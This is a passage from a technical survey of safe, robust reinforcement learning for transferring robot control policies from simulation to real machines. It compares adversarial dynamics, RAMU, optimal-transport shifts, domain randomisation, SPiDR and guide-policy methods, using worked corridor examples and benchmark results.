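He tested the methods on 5-by-5 grids and an inventory problem, scoring each policy by its reward minus 500 for every unit of cost over the budget. The gradual adversary did not always do better than the sorted-list method. On the first grid, where he changed the probability that a move succeeds, the adversarial method scored −77 and an ordinary constrained learner scored −134. The sorted-list method that protected cost scored −200 because its policies met the constraint but never reached the goal. On the second grid, the same sorted-list method did best, scoring −31 to the adversarial method's −48. In the inventory problem, the adversarial method scored −3,059, while a sorted-list version that protected the whole Lagrangian scored 32.

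An adversary that attacks the Lagrangian can also miss a constraint violation, as the corridor with the slick and rough floors shows. The edge route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.8 on the slick floor, and a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.3 on the rough one. While $\lambda$ is below 2, the rough floor gives the lower Lagrangian score, so the adversary picks it. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, it stays there, because the learner measures a cost of 0.3, which is under the budget of 0.6. Training then ends with a policy that exceeds the budget on the slick floor. An adversary that chose the floor and $\lambda$ together would find the violation, because the penalty on the slick floor can grow without limit, but alternating updates can miss it. Starting $\lambda$ above 2 avoids the problem in this example.

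*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) extended the approach to several constraints and continuous states. Its adversary adjusts the parameters of a dynamics model, such as a Gaussian mixture. For finite problems, Bossens and Nitanda prove that the average constraint violation over training falls to the order of $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples. This average uses the dynamics the adversary picked in each round, which may not be the ones that produce the highest constraint costs.

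The theorem also requires a very small uncertainty set. With $m$ constraints and $|A|$ actions, the sum of the absolute changes in probability for each state and action can be at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^4}{2\gamma^2\, m \ln|A|}.$$

For one constraint, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 0.00009, up to a constant the theorem does not specify. The proof therefore applies only to simulators that are almost perfect. The practical version of the algorithm departs from the theory in several ways. Bossens and Nitanda report that it beat robust versions of earlier algorithms in both the worst case and the average when tested on dynamics from the uncertainty set.

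*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) lets the adversary take actions. The next state is $f(s,a,\bar a)$ plus random noise, where $\bar a$ is the adversary's action. The designer can then describe a disturbance directly, for example as a push of limited force, instead of choosing a distance between probability distributions. The algorithm learns $f$ from data and separates uncertainty about $f$, which more data can reduce, from the irreducible random noise.

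### Giving bad outcomes more weight

For a KL ball, there is a shortcut that avoids learning a whole set of dynamics. If $\hat p$ is the simulator's distribution and $V$ the future cost, the worst distribution has the form

$$p(s')\;\propto\;\hat p(s')\,e^{V(s')/\tau}.$$

This is called exponential tilting. The only unknown is the temperature $\tau$, which depends on the size of the ball. In the earlier example with a dry floor, a wet floor and a ledge, the simulator's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the future costs were 0, 1 and 5. With $\tau=5$, the tilted probabilities are about 0.58, 0.20 and 0.22, and the expected future cost rises from 0.7 to 1.32.

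*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network to predict the temperature from recorded runs, all from one simulator with fixed parameters. It applies the method to reward, so low-reward outcomes get the extra weight. But in a deterministic simulator, each action leads to only one next state, so tilting has no effect.

### Random shifts and a risk measure

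Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by moving the next state. Their method, RAMU, assumes a probability distribution over possible dynamics instead of a plain set. It records a step from $s$ to $s'$ in a single training environment, then draws five random shifts $x$ and computes for each one

$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)(1+x).$$

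In the experiments, $x$ is drawn separately for each coordinate and lies between −20% and +20%. If the robot moved 10 centimetres, each of the five virtual steps is between 8 and 12 centimetres long.

The algorithm estimates the future cost after each of the five virtual steps and takes a weighted average, with weights of about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06 from the highest cost to the lowest. If the five costs are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the result is 3.94, between the plain average of 3 and the worst case of 5. A rule that combines possible outcomes into one number like this is called a risk measure. RAMU uses this number to update its estimate of future cost. It does the same for reward, but gives the lowest value the largest weight. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same. Because the shifts are only calculations on recorded data, RAMU needs no adjustable simulator and could learn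 from steps recorded on a real machine.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to a worst case over distributions of models. An imaginary opponent can make the bad models more likely, within limits set by the risk measure, and the policy's average cost over the resulting distribution must stay within the budget. This doesn't guarantee that the cost stays within the budget under each model. Suppose the corridor's slip probability is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.035, 0.05, 0.065 or 0.08. The weights above give an effective slip probability of 0.064, so the robot may take the edge in 91% of its runs. If the true slip probability is 0.08, its expected cost is 0.75, which exceeds the budget of 0.6.

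### The worst shifts instead of random ones

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) aim to satisfy the safety constraint throughout an uncertainty set, which contains all dynamics within a limited optimal-transport cost of the training environment. This cost generalises the Wasserstein distance by letting the designer choose how to measure each movement of probability from one outcome to another.

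Their main theorem shows how to find the worst case without searching over distributions. One can instead move each next state sampled from the training environment to a worse one, provided that the average cost of the moves stays within the limit. The moves that raise future cost the most give exactly the worst-case future cost over the set. The proof requires future cost to satisfy a mild continuity condition and assumes that an optimal way to move the probability exists.

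In practice, one small neural network picks the shifts that raise future cost, and another picks those that lower future reward. Both shift each coordinate by a percentage of its change during the step, as RAMU does, but by only 4% at most, and the root-mean-square shift over all recorded steps is limited to 2%. A network could therefore shift a quarter of the steps by the full 4% and the rest not at all. As in RAMU, the shifted states are used only to estimate future cost and reward, and the robot never experiences them.

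The theorem allows any choice of shifts, so a network that misses the worst one gives a weaker guarantee. The percentage rule also leaves out some obvious dangers, such as a gust of wind or a sloping floor that moves a parked robot. If the simulator leaves the parked robot where it is, 2% of its movement is zero, so no dynamics in the set can move it. A designer who expects such disturbances has to measure the shifts differently, for example in centimetres.

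### Disturbing the robot's actions

An engineer who doesn't want to model the dynamics can instead disturb the robot's commands while the policy trains in the simulator. Zubia and colleagues compare three ways of doing this, none of which requires a model of the target environment or changes to the simulator's parameters.

With random action noise, the robot executes a blend of its own command and a random one, in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. With adversarial noise, the second command comes from a policy $\bar\pi$ that learns to maximise cost. The third method leaves the commands alone and adds an entropy bonus to the reward,

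$$\alpha \log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

which is large when the policy takes an action that it rarely chooses. This encourages the policy to vary its actions instead of always picking the same one.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how to train an adversary that adds a limited shift to each of the robot's commands. While the robot's policy is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, so finding the most harmful shifts is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Training can alternate between the adversary and the policy.

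### Which dynamics the action disturbances cover

The covered dynamics are easiest to write down for a version of adversarial noise that usually executes the robot's command but replaces it with the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. The policy then experiences

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_{a'}\bar\pi(a'\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a').$$

If the policy meets its budget against every $\bar\pi$, it is safe under all dynamics of this form. These dynamics are within a total variation distance of $\alpha$ from the simulator, but they don't include all dynamics within that distance, because the adversary can only cause outcomes that some action could cause. In the corridor, the riskiest action causes a slip with probability 0.05 in the simulator, so an adversary that only switches between the two routes can't raise the slip probability to 0.08, whatever the value of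 $\alpha$.

Shifting the commands can reproduce some physical changes exactly. For example, if the command is a force, making a frictionless cart 50% heavier has the same effect as reducing every command by a third. So for a policy that doesn't randomise, an adversary that may shift each command by up to a third of the maximum force covers the heavier cart. Extra friction is harder to cover because the necessary shift grows with speed.

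If the cart balances a pole, there may be no shift that matches the change. The motor pushes only the cart, and a longer pole responds differently to the cart's motion, so a shift that gave the pole the correct motion would generally give the cart the wrong one.

Random noise covers less than an adversary. It gives the policy one altered environment, in which each transition is an average over the noise. Meeting the budget there proves safety only for those averaged dynamics, unless there is some further argument. The corridor has such an argument. Suppose that steering noise makes a robot slip with probability 0.032 at a step where it would otherwise have kept its footing. The slip probability on the edge then becomes

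$$1-(1-0.05)(1-0.032)\approx 0.08.$$

Cost in the corridor rises with $p$, so a policy that meets the budget with this noise is also safe for every smaller $p$.

This conversion fails on the detour. The same noise would raise the detour's slip probability from 0.0125 to about 0.044, but the true value in the target is 0.02. Matching that value would take noise that causes an extra slip with probability 0.0076, less than a quarter as much. On a real robot, the right amount of noise could differ for every state and action, and calculating it would require knowing the target dynamics. Zubia and colleagues cite proofs that a disturbance of size $\alpha$ protects against some range of dynamics $\delta$. They add that a formula relating the two exists only in specific scenarios, so they tried several values of $\alpha$ and measured the results.

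*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) connects the entropy bonus to a worst case over dynamics, but the objective in its proof differs from the usual reward plus a bonus. It uses the logarithm of the reward and includes the randomness of the next state. The result also concerns reward, not a separate safety cost.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) concerns uncertain rewards. It proves that for any set of possible reward functions, there is another reward function for which training with an entropy bonus produces the robust policy. But the proof builds that reward function from the robust policy, so one would have to solve the robust problem first.

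An entropy bonus can increase the safety cost because it rewards varied actions whether or not they are dangerous. A corridor robot that always takes the detour has an expected cost of 0.2 when $p=0.08$. If a large entropy bonus makes it choose each route half the time, the expected cost rises to 0.5.

### Tests with changed robots

Queeney and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated robots from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of control tasks with adjustable safety constraints and physical parameters. Like Queeney and Benosman, they trained each policy with one value of a physical parameter, then varied that value during testing.

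| Robot and tasks | A step costs 1 if | Changed parameter | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing up the pole | The cart leaves its permitted range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Walker: walk, run | A joint moves too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Quadruped: walk, run | A joint angle is out of range | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

An episode has 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 100. For each task and method, the researchers trained five policies for a million steps each and ran each policy ten times in every test environment. All the methods used the same underlying algorithm, CRPO. The table shows the share of policy and test environment combinations that met the budget. Reward and cost are relative to CRPO without protection.

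| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost | Extra requirement while collecting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Optimal-transport shifts | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 | None |
| Adversary replaces 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary |
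| Domain randomisation, correct parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Adjustable simulator |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Adjustable simulator |

The optimal-transport method and the stronger adversary were about equally safe, but the adversary's policies earned less reward. RAMU's results suggest that its risk measure matters less than its random shifts. With a plain average of the shifted outcomes, the share within budget rose from 51% to 74%, and weighting the bad outcomes more heavily added only 6 more percentage points.

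Domain randomisation with the correct parameter had an advantage because its training range covered the middle half of the test range. It earned the most reward, but on the running tasks its policies often broke the constraint outside their training range. It also maximises only average performance over the simulators.

For the wrong-parameter test, the researchers varied the pole's mass during training instead of its length. For the other two robots, they varied ground friction instead of the torso. This gave almost no benefit over training in a single simulator, and on Cartpole it led to more violations. Randomising the simulator therefore helps only if the designer has some idea of what will differ in the target. RAMU's shifts did much better without that knowledge.

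The adversary also raises the safety cost during training. For the quadruped, policies trained with it had almost no safety cost in the tests but the highest of any method during training, because the adversary's bad actions were actually carried out. If the training environment is a real machine, the optimal-transport method is a better choice, since it had the lowest safety cost during training in these experiments.

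With a Lagrangian solver instead of CRPO, the share within budget was 62% without protection and 92% with optimal-transport shifts, so the gain doesn't depend on the solver. The Lagrangian policies broke the constraint more often during training, though.

Even in the best of these results, 8% of cases were over budget. Queeney and colleagues don't expect their policies to be safe in every test environment, since training protects only against dynamics in the chosen set. Nobody has shown that making the torso 50% denser changes each step by only about 2%, so the theorem may not apply to the hardest tests. The simulated tasks were deterministic, and each test changed only one parameter. These tests give no evidence about delayed commands, or about a robot that is both heavier and on a smoother floor.

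## Randomised simulators with a penalty for disagreement

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many simulators instead of disturbing a single one. An engineer lists the physical parameters that may differ in the target environment, such as mass, friction or motor strength, and chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over their values. Each simulator runs with its own parameters $\xi$, drawn from $\mu$. Most roboticists use this method to move a policy from simulation to a real machine, because a graphics processor can run thousands of simulators in parallel and the rest of the training stays the same.

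### How an average hides a violation

For a CMDP, domain randomisation solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

The constraint limits the average cost over the simulators, so low costs in some can offset high costs in others. In the corridor, let $p$ be uniform between 0.03 and 0.08. The edge route then has an average cost of 0.55, which is within the budget of 0.6, so the robot always takes it. But its cost exceeds the budget in the 40% of simulators where $p$ is above 0.06, and is 0.8 in a target with $p=0.08$.

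Widening the range doesn't necessarily help. If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 0.11, its average is still 0.055 and the robot still takes the edge, although the cost in the target could now be as high as 1.1. As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, from 0.4–0.6 to eventually 0.1–0.9. The trained policies still exceeded the budget in the test environment.

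Such failures can also have causes other than averaging. In the three-state example by As and colleagues, all the simulators have the same dynamics, which give slightly too low a probability of landing in the costly state, so domain randomisation picks the unsafe action whatever the distribution $\mu$.

### A penalty for mismatch

As and colleagues call their own algorithm SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It keeps the randomised simulators and changes only the cost. The starting point is the bound on real cost that uses the Wasserstein distance $D_W$ and the Lipschitz constant $L_C$ of future cost. Averaged over the simulators, it is

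$$C_{P^*}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_\xi}\big[D_W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\big]\Big],$$

where $\nu_\xi$ is the policy's visitation measure in simulator $\xi$. The second term depends only on how wrong the simulators are in the states that the policy visits. An algorithm can therefore charge for it one step at a time, like any other cost. The penalised cost in the paper is

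$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_\xi D_W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a).$$

A policy that stays where the simulators are accurate pays a small penalty, so each policy gets its own safety margin.

This formula is more cautious than the bound requires, for two reasons. It uses the distance from the target to the farthest simulator instead of the average distance. It also includes an unnecessary factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalties add up over the run, so a penalty of $\gamma L_C D_W$ per step would already cover the bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, the extra factor makes the penalty 100 times larger.

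In the corridor there is no discounting and a slip adds 1 to the cost, so the penalty for a step equals the gap in slip probability. Suppose the target has $p=0.08$. The simulators' average $p$ is 0.055, so the average gap is 0.025 per step on the edge and a quarter of that, 0.00625, on the detour. The largest gaps, from the simulator with $p=0.03$, are twice as big. The robot may again choose its route at random at the start of each run.

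| Penalty per step | Cost in training, edge | Cost in training, detour | Share of runs on the edge | Reward | Cost in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.14 | All | 10 | 0.80 |
| Average gap | 0.80 | 0.20 | 67% | 8.67 | 0.60 |
| Largest gap | 1.05 | 0.26 | 43% | 7.71 | 0.46 |

Using the average gap gives the same solution as the robust problem again, with the robot taking the edge in two-thirds of its runs. Using the largest gap also keeps the robot safe, but lowers the reward by almost one more point.

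### What the safety theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy which solves the penalised problem satisfies $C_{P^*}(\pi)\le d$ in the target. For any policy, the penalties add up to at least the extra term in the bound, so the average penalised cost is at least the real cost. If the penalised cost is within the budget $d$, the real cost must be too.

The theorem depends on the following conditions:

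- The target and the simulators have the same states, actions, rewards, costs, discount and starting states. Only the dynamics differ.
- For every policy that depends only on the current state, future cost and future reward satisfy the Lipschitz condition, in the target and in every simulator. The quadruped's joint-limit cost breaks this condition.
- At every state and action, the largest Wasserstein distance between the target and a simulator is finite.
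- Some policy meets the penalised constraint.
- The trained policy really meets the constraint on average over all of $\mu$. In practice, the algorithm estimates this average from a sample of simulators.
- The penalty uses the true values of $L_C$ and $D_W$, or something larger.

Unlike a guarantee over an uncertainty set, the theorem allows the target to differ from every simulator by any finite distance, as long as the penalty accounts for that distance. The last condition is therefore the most important, and no designer can check it before the robot has run in the target.

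### Disagreement as a substitute for mismatch

SPiDR therefore replaces the ideal penalty with one that needs only simulated data. It gives the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different parameters, collects their predictions $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ of the next state, and adds up the variance of each coordinate:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

The cost for the step becomes $c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$. The weight $\lambda$ is a fixed number here, not a Lagrange multiplier.

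Suppose four simulators predict that a robot will next be at 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02 metres. The variance is 0.00025. If the predictions were twice as far apart, the variance would be four times as large, but the Wasserstein distance between simulators would only double. A penalty weight that suits large disagreements is therefore too low for small ones. The variance also depends on the units. In centimetres, the same four predictions have a variance of 2.5, so position would count for much more relative to the other coordinates.

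As and colleagues mapped $v$ for a cart that balances a pole. It generally grew with the strength of the motor command and, for any nonzero command, peaked when the pole was nearly upright. A penalty makes sense there because a small error determines which way the pole falls.

However, disagreement among simulators is different from how far they are from the target environment. If all the simulators make the same error, their predictions agree and the error adds nothing to the variance. In the cart-pole task in the benchmark tests, for example, the training simulators differed only in the strength of the motor, while the test environment also had a pole of a different length. When the motor is idle, its strength has no effect, so all the training simulators predict the same next state and the penalty is zero, even though a longer pole would swing differently.

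The variance can also be large when the simulators agree. Suppose we record a slip in the corridor as 1 and no slip as 0. With a large ensemble, the variance is about 0.052 on the edge and 0.0136 on the detour. A weight of $\lambda=0.48$ turns these into penalties of 0.025 and 0.0065, almost the same as the ones that restored the robust answer. But this close match is a coincidence, because more than 99% of the edge's variance comes from the randomness of slipping. The edge's variance would be the same if every simulator had $p=0.055$.

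### When the variance bounds the mismatch

As and colleagues prove a second theorem to connect the variance to the real mismatch. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\max_\xi D_W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\le \frac{2}{h}\,v(s,a)+K\varepsilon+R_n,$$

where $K$ is a constant and $R_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows.

This result needs three more assumptions. The state space must be bounded. The target and every simulator must lie within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the simulators' average dynamics. At every state and action, the predictions must lie at an average distance of at least $h>0$ from their mean. A smaller $h$ requires a larger weight.

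A deterministic physics engine can't satisfy both the first and the third assumption if its parameters vary continuously. Where a parameter affects the next state, each simulator puts all its probability on its own prediction, but the average of the simulators gives that point zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. Where no parameter affects the next state, as with the idle motor, the predictions have no spread. Adding random noise to the simulators would avoid the problem. To justify the minimum spread, As and colleagues point out that real systems are noisy, but the variance comes from the simulators.

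The bound is also too loose to use for small ensembles. The proof uses a finite number of states, and $R_n$ grows with that number. For two states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, one part of $R_n$ is already about 2.5 times the diameter of the state space, although $D_W$ can't exceed the diameter. The theorem shows that a large enough $\lambda$ exists under its assumptions, but it doesn't give a value for a particular robot, so the support for the computed penalty comes from experiments.

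### Training and choosing the settings

SPiDR changes only the data collection in ordinary domain randomisation:

1. Draw $N$ sets of parameters from $\mu$. The policy runs in these simulators.
2. For each of them, draw $n$ more sets of parameters to form an ensemble.
3. At each step, let the policy choose an action, and advance the running simulator to get the next state, the reward and the cost.
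4. Give the same state and action to the ensemble, and compute $v$ from its predictions.
5. Record the cost as $c+\lambda v$, discard the predictions and continue from the running simulator's next state.
6. Pass the recorded runs to any CMDP solver.

With $n=1$ the variance is zero, and the method reduces to plain domain randomisation. As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators on three tasks. With eight or more, the policies stayed within the budget on all three, and larger ensembles had little effect on reward. Up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than without the penalty.

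Choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ is harder. As and colleagues first record the typical size of $v$ in simulation, then choose a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself. They deploy the policy with the largest weight on the real robot, then lower the weight step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the real race car they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65. With a weight of 45, the car stayed within its budget and still reached the goal.

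Only the first deployment in this procedure is zero-shot. Its safety depends on the penalty's starting weight being large enough. Matching the penalty to the size of the cost doesn't ensure this, because the cost function doesn't measure how far the simulator is from the real robot. To choose the weight, As and colleagues advise using prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator has been. Later deployments use real data to recover reward that the first policy gave up.

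A simpler alternative is to train with a lower budget. On the real race car, As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and zero. Both reduced the real cost, but not enough to meet the limit. With a budget of zero, the solver also failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. Lowering the budget has the same effect as penalising every state equally, so it doesn't account for where the simulators are unreliable.

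### Tests on two real robots

The strongest evidence for SPiDR comes from hardware experiments. On their project page, As and colleagues describe one task in which a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles made of tyres. The car's cost included the kinetic energy of each collision and 1 for each step outside the arena. In the other task, a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, had to follow speed and direction commands. It incurred a joint-limit cost when a joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide.

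As and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds and tested each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the quadruped. All quadruped policies received the same sequences of commands.

| Method | Race car | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget, no falls |
| Domain randomisation | Far over budget | Far over budget |
| RAMU | Not tested | Followed the commands in 12% of trials, fell in the rest |

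The penalty did not noticeably reduce performance. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and the real robot. When As and colleagues repeated the quadruped test with PPO as the learning algorithm, SPiDR again met the budget on the robot, while domain randomisation met it only in simulation.

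The result for RAMU, the method that randomly shifts recorded next states, is less informative. RAMU was run with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, with no domain randomisation. As and colleagues suggest that this is why the robot fell, and that RAMU might do better if combined with randomised simulators.

The comparison with domain randomisation is fairer because the two methods differ only in the penalty. Still, tuning $\lambda$ on the real robots gave SPiDR information that domain randomisation did not use. The tests covered only one car and one model of quadruped, so they can't show how often a value of $\lambda$ chosen in advance would be large enough on a new machine.

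### Tests between simulators

In a larger set of tests, As and colleagues used another simulator as the target. In five of the six tasks, at least one physical parameter was fixed in training but varied in the test. In the sixth, the race car, the training model lacked some forces.

| Task | Varied among training simulators | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing up the pole | Motor strength | Pole length |
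| Walker: walk | Motor strength | Torso length |
| Quadruped: run | Lifting and extending motors | Torso density, friction, turning motors |
| Humanoid: walk | Hip motors | Friction, knee motors |
| Point robot: reach goals among hazards | Motor strength | Damping, mass |
| Race car: reach a goal | Parameters such as throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks, whereas domain randomisation and training in a single simulator exceeded it on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the cartpole, walker, quadruped and humanoid tasks. Only SPiDR stayed within the budget on the race car.

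These tests put domain randomisation at a disadvantage by design, because its simulators never varied the parameter that changed later. Randomising the wrong parameter had also given almost no benefit in the tests by Queeney and colleagues. The six tasks therefore show that SPiDR can cope with a change the designer did not foresee, but not how much SPiDR adds when the designer has randomised the right parameter.

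The race car result also shows that the penalty can help even when all the training simulators share an error. None of them included tyre forces, so their disagreement could not directly measure the effect of those forces. The penalty probably helped because fast driving and sharp turns, where tyre forces matter, also make the simulators disagree about other things, such as the effect of the throttle. It made the car drive more slowly, which reduced both the disagreement and the effect of the missing forces. If those forces had acted mainly where the simulators agreed, the penalty would not have reduced their effect.

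As and colleagues also found that the total penalty was larger than the difference between training cost and test cost on all six tasks. On the humanoid it was only slightly larger, so the penalty added almost no unnecessary caution there. Checking this requires running the policy in the test environment, so a designer can't do it before a zero-shot deployment.

The same penalty works for a policy that doesn't receive the simulator's full state. In one version of the cartpole task, the policy received only three small greyscale images at a time, while the penalty used the exact positions and speeds from the simulator. The policy stayed within its budget under changed dynamics, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

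### Results from other groups

SPiDR did less well in Han and Feng's tests, where it went slightly over its budget in the navigation task but not in the driving task.

Tangri and Calliess tested SPiDR on three other tasks, with 20 training runs for each. A simulated cheetah had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, a robot had to reach goals among 16 hazards, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. They deliberately made each training simulator too optimistic. SPiDR repeatedly retrained its policy in simulation and deployed each new version without testing it first. It stayed safe on all three tasks but earned less reward than Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu, which tests each candidate policy on data from the target environment.

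Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty weight separately for each target environment. They count SPiDR as using no data from the target, but a weight tuned to a target contains information about it. Their results support the claim that some weight makes the policy safe without destroying its performance, but do not show whether a designer could find that weight without access to the target.

Other recent work has transferred policies to hardware using domain randomisation without a penalty for disagreement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained control policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid had to walk, squat and crawl within posture limits, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground when squatting. The drone had to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles,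 some of which moved towards it. The humanoid's simulators varied friction, disturbances to the body and sensor errors, and the drone's varied thrust, drag and delays. The policies then ran on the real machines with no further training.

Their method controls how much each training update may raise the cost. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $g(\theta)$ the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit. The algorithm picks the change $\Delta$ that is closest to the direction of greatest improvement in the task, subject to

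$$\kappa\,g(\theta)+\nabla g(\theta)^\top\Delta+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\le0,$$

with positive constants $\kappa$ and $\beta$. If the policy is well within the limit, $g(\theta)$ is negative and the update may raise the cost a little. If the policy is over the limit, the update has to lower the cost. The safety cost also rises slightly as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe set, which encourages the policy to keep some distance from it. That distance leaves some room for error in the target, but nothing in the method ties it to the size of the mismatch.

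Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, later ones exceed the limit by at most a small margin, with high probability. The margin shrinks as the algorithm collects more simulated runs and its estimates become less biased. This guarantee covers only the dynamics used in training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments broke some of its assumptions, including the required number of runs and the limit on step size.

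In simulation, the new method violated the safety limits much less often than PPO without a safety constraint. In hardware flights, the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues report no violation rate for these flights, so the flights are only weak evidence that the policy stayed within its safety limit.

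## Learning on in the target under a safe guide

A policy that must be safe from its first run in the target gives up reward to allow for conditions that may never occur there. In the corridor, a robot that must be safe for slip probabilities up to $p=0.12$ takes the edge in only a third of its runs. If the floor actually has $p=0.08$, the robot could take the edge in two-thirds of its runs and stay within its budget. Learning in the target can recover that reward, but every policy the robot runs while learning must also be safe. An ordinary constrained learner doesn't ensure this, as the Lagrangian learner in the corridor showed.

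### Limiting the harm from each mistake

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, allowed a robot arm to make mistakes in the target but limited the damage they could do. Software caps the torque of every joint at $T_{\lim}$. Let $p_u$ be the probability that the policy violates its safety constraint. If the damage from a violation is at most proportional to the cap, then in suitable units the expected damage stays below a limit $D_{\text{safe}}$ whenever

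$$p_u\,T_{\lim}\le D_{\text{safe}}.$$

The cap starts below $D_{\text{safe}}$, so the limit holds even if the policy is certain to violate the constraint. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates the policy, measures $p_u$ and sets the next cap to

$$T_{\lim}=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p_u+\Delta_1+\Delta_2}.$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are allowances for the extra violations that the new cap and the new policy, respectively, may cause. Held and colleagues set $\Delta_1$ to the probability that the policy commands a torque at or beyond the old cap, as if every such command could become unsafe. With $D_{\text{safe}}=2$, a measured violation rate of 10% and allowances totalling 10%, the cap is 10. If the rate later falls to 2% and the allowances to 3%, the cap rises to 40.

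In their experiments, the arm improved while its expected damage stayed within the limit. But the formula uses the measured violation rate without allowing for sampling error. After ten runs without a violation, the estimate is zero, although a policy that violates its constraint in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten runs without a violation about 6% of the time. The method also works only if weaker motors are safer. That is plausible for an arm that may bump into people, but a walking robot with too little torque can't catch itself when it stumbles.

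### Training a guide without a task

Yang and colleagues leave the motors at full strength and use two policies. The guide trains in the source and learns only to avoid cost. The student trains in the target, where it also learns the task, and the guide takes over when the student gets into an unsafe situation.

The guide trains before anyone has fixed the task, so it has no task reward. With no reward at all, it could satisfy its constraint by standing still, and would then be of little use to the student. Yang and colleagues therefore reward movement:

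$$r_b(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|f(s)-f(s')\|\,\big],$$

where $f$ picks out some features of the state, such as the robot's position, and $s'$ is the next state. In their experiments the bonus is simply the distance covered in a step. A robot that drives in circles earns it too, so they combine it with an entropy bonus. The guide maximises both subject to its cost budget, using a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm.

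A guide trained with the entropy bonus alone was safe, but it explored a much smaller part of the map, and its students needed more steps in the target to find a good policy. Many students with different tasks can use the same guide, so it only has to be trained once.

### Handing over control

The student acts at the start of each run in the target. As soon as a step incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the run. Yang and colleagues call this rule control-switch.

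The rule keeps the expected cost within the budget if the guide is safe from every state and after any first action, as their transfer theorem assumes. Suppose the first cost comes at step $T$, where the student takes action $a_T$ in state $s_T$. The run has cost nothing so far, so its total expected cost is

$$\gamma^T Q^c_{\text{guide}}(s_T,a_T)\le d,$$

which covers the student's costly action and everything the guide does afterwards.

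The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because a single slip costs 1 and the budget is only 0.6. Suppose the robot can change route at any step, the student always takes the edge and the guide always takes the detour. With $p=0.08$, the student lasts 7.07 steps on average, which leaves 2.93 for the guide. The expected cost is

$$7.07\times0.08+2.93\times0.02\approx0.62.$$

This is far below the 0.8 for a student on its own, but still slightly over the budget. If a slip meant a fall over the edge, the handover would come too late to help.

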